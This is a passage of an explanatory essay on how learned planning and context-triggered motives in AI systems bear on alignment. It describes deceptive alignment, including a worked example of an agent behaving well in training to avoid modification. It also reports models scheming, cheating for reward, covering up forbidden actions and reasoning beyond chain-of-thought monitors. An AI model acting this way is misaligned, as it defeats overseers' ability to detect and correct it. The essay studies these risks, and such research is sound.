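Written reasoning doesn't always come before the decision it appears to support. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged a model toward a wrong answer, and the model often wrote an explanation that justified it. They regard this as planning in both directions, because the model settles on the answer first and then writes an explanation that leads up to it. The four-in-a-row models were different, since deleting what they had written about a move often changed the move.

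Newer models can also solve much harder problems without writing out any steps. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In one of its tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to a news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve would take about 6 minutes.

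OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better text prediction after a model's initial training, before any reinforcement learning. Some changes to a network's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. These results fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding that hidden planning increases with scale. Their largest model had only 14 billion parameters and often failed to rhyme, so their finding that planning far ahead is rare may not apply to the strongest current models.

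The time a student takes to solve a problem indicates how hard it is, but not how a model solves it. A student may spend most of 40 minutes trying approaches that fail, while a model with a very capable heuristic could recognise the type of problem and go straight to an approach that works. A model might instead search, trying several approaches in parallel within its layers and keeping the most promising. The test scores are compatible with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine the inside of these models as closely as they have examined the Sokoban network.

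## What each mechanism would mean for alignment

Companies release language models without knowing which mechanism governs them, so they have to prepare for the failures of both. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that searches for ways to maximise the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, this keeps the floors clean. If the robot later gets a chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again. Another robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. Both robots competently use what they know about dust and floors to do the wrong thing.

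A robot with the subroutine "if there is dust ahead, sweep it" could do equally well in training. It would never scatter dust, because nothing in it predicts that scattering leads to more sweeping. But it might sweep up a child's sand drawing and ignore a sticky patch that doesn't look like dust.

An agent that searches over plans can also fail because it learns more. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, so it stops once it learns the truth. The robot with the dust rule would keep cleaning, since its rule doesn't depend on any belief about what happens to the dirt.

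If a robot searches over plans, a tester who has seen it empty a potted plant can guess what it will do in a sandpit. A failure caused by one subroutine is a poor guide to failures caused by others, and random testing may not find those. If a harmful subroutine responds to something present in one situation in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss it 90% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 30,000 tests.

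A related question, raised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. The answer would not settle which mechanism is at work, because a search that predicts badly can produce nonsensical actions, and subroutines can competently steer a mouse to the wrong corner of a maze.

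### Deceptive alignment

Tests are least informative if an agent behaves well only to avoid being changed by training, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their account, a mesa-optimiser learns that training will modify it if it scores badly on the base objective. Modification might replace its mesa-objective, so it acts as if it shared the base objective until the threat of modification has passed, and then pursues its own.

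Their example is an agent that plays five rounds on a 3×3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Only the first two rounds are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective to reaching A. The agent therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in both training rounds and to B afterwards, but only once if it goes to B immediately.

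This calculation assumes that later rounds matter as much to the agent as the present one. If each round counted half as much as the one before, the three later visits would be worth 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 0.44 of an immediate visit, and deception would leave the agent worse off.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a deceptive agent needs an objective that extends across changes to its weights. The agent must also know that training selects it for a particular base objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. They are unsure what would produce such a long-lasting objective, though tasks that require planning across episodes might. Once the agent is fully deceptive, they argue, training has little left to correct, so the mesa-objective stays mostly the same. Since many objectives fit the training data and few match the intended one, the mesa-objective that remains is probably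 wrong.

None of this requires a separately stored objective. The agent has to predict what training will do to it, and something that favours later results has to influence its plans while it decides how to behave. That could be a shard that works through a planner. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but that it does so for animal welfare in some contexts related to animal welfare, and for harmlessness in certain others. The essay acknowledges that the model might care about both values in both kinds of context.

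The claim that deception would be consistent depends more on the agent having a single, lasting objective. If a shard sometimes drew the agent toward B without engaging the planner, the agent would sometimes go to B during training, and training would weaken the shard. An agent made only of reflexes, like agent A, could not be deceptively aligned, because it cannot predict the effects of training.

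A context-triggered motive can also survive training without deception. In the two-action example, rewards changed only the weights of active features. A motive left over from earlier training on text might therefore persist because later training never triggers it, although that training could still change it in a deep network, where contexts share weights. If something triggered the motive later, developers would see good behaviour in training and bad behaviour afterwards, as they would with a deceptive agent.

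### Predicting motives from what training selects

*The behavioral selection model* tries to predict an AI's motives without first settling how it works inside. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation that influences the AI's actions and may be active only in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that makes training strengthen it. One way to measure its influence in a given context is to remove it and calculate

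KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ normal action probabilities),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For Leela's look-ahead, this number would vary from one chess position to another.

The essay identifies three kinds of motive that training would favour equally in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at keeping their influence over the AI's behaviour. Schemers want something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and seek influence to get it. A kludge is a mixture of motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a grader, that together earn the maximum reward. The essay's example of a context-dependent motive is a model studied at Anthropic that tried to cheat for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

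A kludge resembles a collection of shards, and a schemer resembles a deceptive mesa-optimiser, but the essay explicitly makes no claim about internal mechanisms. It uses "motivation" broadly to describe how inputs lead to actions, so even a tendency to close every open bracket counts. A network could therefore be a schemer in this sense without containing a separate evaluator.

Selection alone doesn't determine whether training produces fitness-seekers, schemers or kludges, so the essay also considers other reasons training might favour one over another. One general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many specific ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Specific motives may be faster to act on, which favours kludges. These arguments parallel the compression and computation arguments about search and are similarly inconclusive.

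The diversity of training also affects which motives an AI develops. In an unfamiliar training environment, an AI may know what would earn reward without having a specific motive to do it, so training strengthens more general motives such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one specific motive for each might be enough to earn reward.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, explains why the distinction matters even if all three kinds behave identically in training. A capable reward-seeker has reason to look for new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. A kludge tuned to the training tasks is less likely to pursue new strategies competently, though the original essay warns that some kludges would still favour taking over the world if they got the chance. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves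 out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. This is a large omission because reflection was the central point of dispute between Turner and Soares.

### Replacing the goal of a search

If a model searches over plans, developers might be able to keep the search and change its goal. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the model's search process and its internal concept for the goal they want, such as following the user's intentions, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

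The proposal assumes that the model contains a retargetable search that developers can locate. It also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which roughly holds that different learners arrive at many of the same concepts, so the model would have a usable version of the concept the developers need. Wentworth expected that developers would have to write the goal in the model's internal language instead of finding it ready-made, and would have to repeat the procedure throughout training. He did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The method is attractive because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem of making a mesa-objective match the base objective, but it would not solve the problem of choosing the right goal.

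Shah doubted that the AI systems that matter would contain such a search, because this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works and heuristics use computation more efficiently. A model might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work would then be in generating them, so changing the goal used to compare them might have little effect. Shah also preferred methods that, unlike retargeting, remain useful when researchers can read only part of a network. For example, in a debate between AI systems, one could use a partial reading of its opponent's network to point out that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

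Shah and Wentworth had been imagining different systems. Shah imagined one large search with a built-in goal, and expected training to fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth imagined a general search procedure that the system calls repeatedly on new subproblems. Shah asked what would decide which problems to work on, since that part would also need aligning. Wentworth replied that developers should replace only the goal of the outermost call and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that this could work in such a system, but still expected search to play a minor role in practice.

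They also disagreed about whether the method would work on a person whose brain researchers could read and edit. Wentworth thought it basically would, because people already pursue almost arbitrary goals at work, such as finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice. But he added that most people spend little time using this ability, and that someone with one permanently fixed goal would be very unlike a normal human.

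Another commenter used the chess engine Stockfish to argue that a retargeted search would perform badly. If Stockfish's goal became having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its search would still run, but its rules for recognising winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Someone replied that a generally capable AI could pursue a new goal inefficiently and still do well enough, unless it faced strong competition from unmodified AIs. This objection is therefore mainly about competitiveness. *The pointer resolution problem* raises a more basic difficulty. Even if a model has a concept of what people care about, that concept may be very fuzzy.

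The networks examined so far give the proposal limited support. Researchers could only partly redirect the maze network. They could edit the Sokoban network's plans but found no separate goal to replace. Language models accept almost any goal in a prompt, which looks like the flexible search Wentworth described. But Shah's question applies to them too, because nobody has shown what determines whether a model adopts the goal it is given.

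### Shaping which subroutines form

Developers who follow shard theory would try to influence an agent's motives as they form, by choosing which behaviour to reinforce and when. To make an agent seek coins, they would reward it for reaching coins in many places, so that no other feature accompanies the reward as reliably. Varying the coin's position worked well in CoinRun, but varying the cheese's position did not fully remove the maze networks' tendency to head for the corner.

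Timing matters because training can reinforce only what the agent tries. *The behavioral selection model* describes an AI that is caught and penalised early in training for one way of cheating, and so never discovers a subtler way that would have earned more reward. Suppose the early penalties reduce the chance of trying the subtler way to 0.1% per episode. The AI has a 37% chance of going the next 1,000 episodes without trying it. At 1% per episode, the chance would be about 0.004%. Good early training can protect an intended motive from a flawed reward, but only if the AI continues to explore little.

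Developers can also change the instructions to fit what training rewards, a method called inoculation prompting. If the reward system can't distinguish cheating from honest work, developers can tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then still following instructions, so rewarding the cheating is less likely to weaken its tendency to follow them.

Shaping doesn't require anyone to find a search module, so it could be used whichever mechanism the network learns. But developers can't yet predict which motives their rewards will produce. If they keep adjusting training until a model passes their evaluations, they may give it a separate drive to behave well in evaluations, or make it more aware of being evaluated. The essay suggests that such adjustments made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more aware of evaluations to some extent.

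### Checking what a model is aiming at

Some behavioural tests can distinguish between motives. *The behavioral selection model* describes an "honest test" in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove its tendency to do so. An AI that wants to keep its influence refuses, to avoid discovery. An AI with the motives its developers intended also refuses, so passing the test doesn't rule out scheming.

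Checking a model's internals would be simplest if the model had one explicit objective that researchers could find and read. If it had many context-triggered motives, they would have to find each one and its triggers. A complete account of the network would help in either case, but the groups that set out to produce such accounts have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could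 improve safety within 18 months.

The update also gives reasons for urgency: newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude models have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress than complete accounts of how models work. Anthropic's monitors already use these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

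*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of a language model, trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

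This is relevant to deceptive alignment, because an agent that hides its aims during training has to know something about its situation. But a model can notice a test without having a hidden goal. A description of one activation also wouldn't show whether the model compared plans, or reveal a motive that nothing in the test had triggered. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find it "tells us little".

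Others are more hopeful about understanding networks in detail. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers have misread individual neurons as arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

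*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. These claims are not directly comparable, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing what the network does with it. In the Sokoban network, the rule for extending a path by one square is easy to describe, but researchers had to trace how many such rules interact before they could see a search. Readable neurons would therefore probably help more with finding the triggers of simple subroutines than with identifying the objective of a search.

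Developers might also use internal measurements during training to select against unwanted motives directly. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that an AI would find it harder to fake these measurements than to fake good behaviour, because it has little deliberate low-level control over its activations. But training could still change the activations so that the measurement no longer detects the motive, while leaving the motive intact. Developers who train against one measurement would therefore need another, kept out of training, to check the result.
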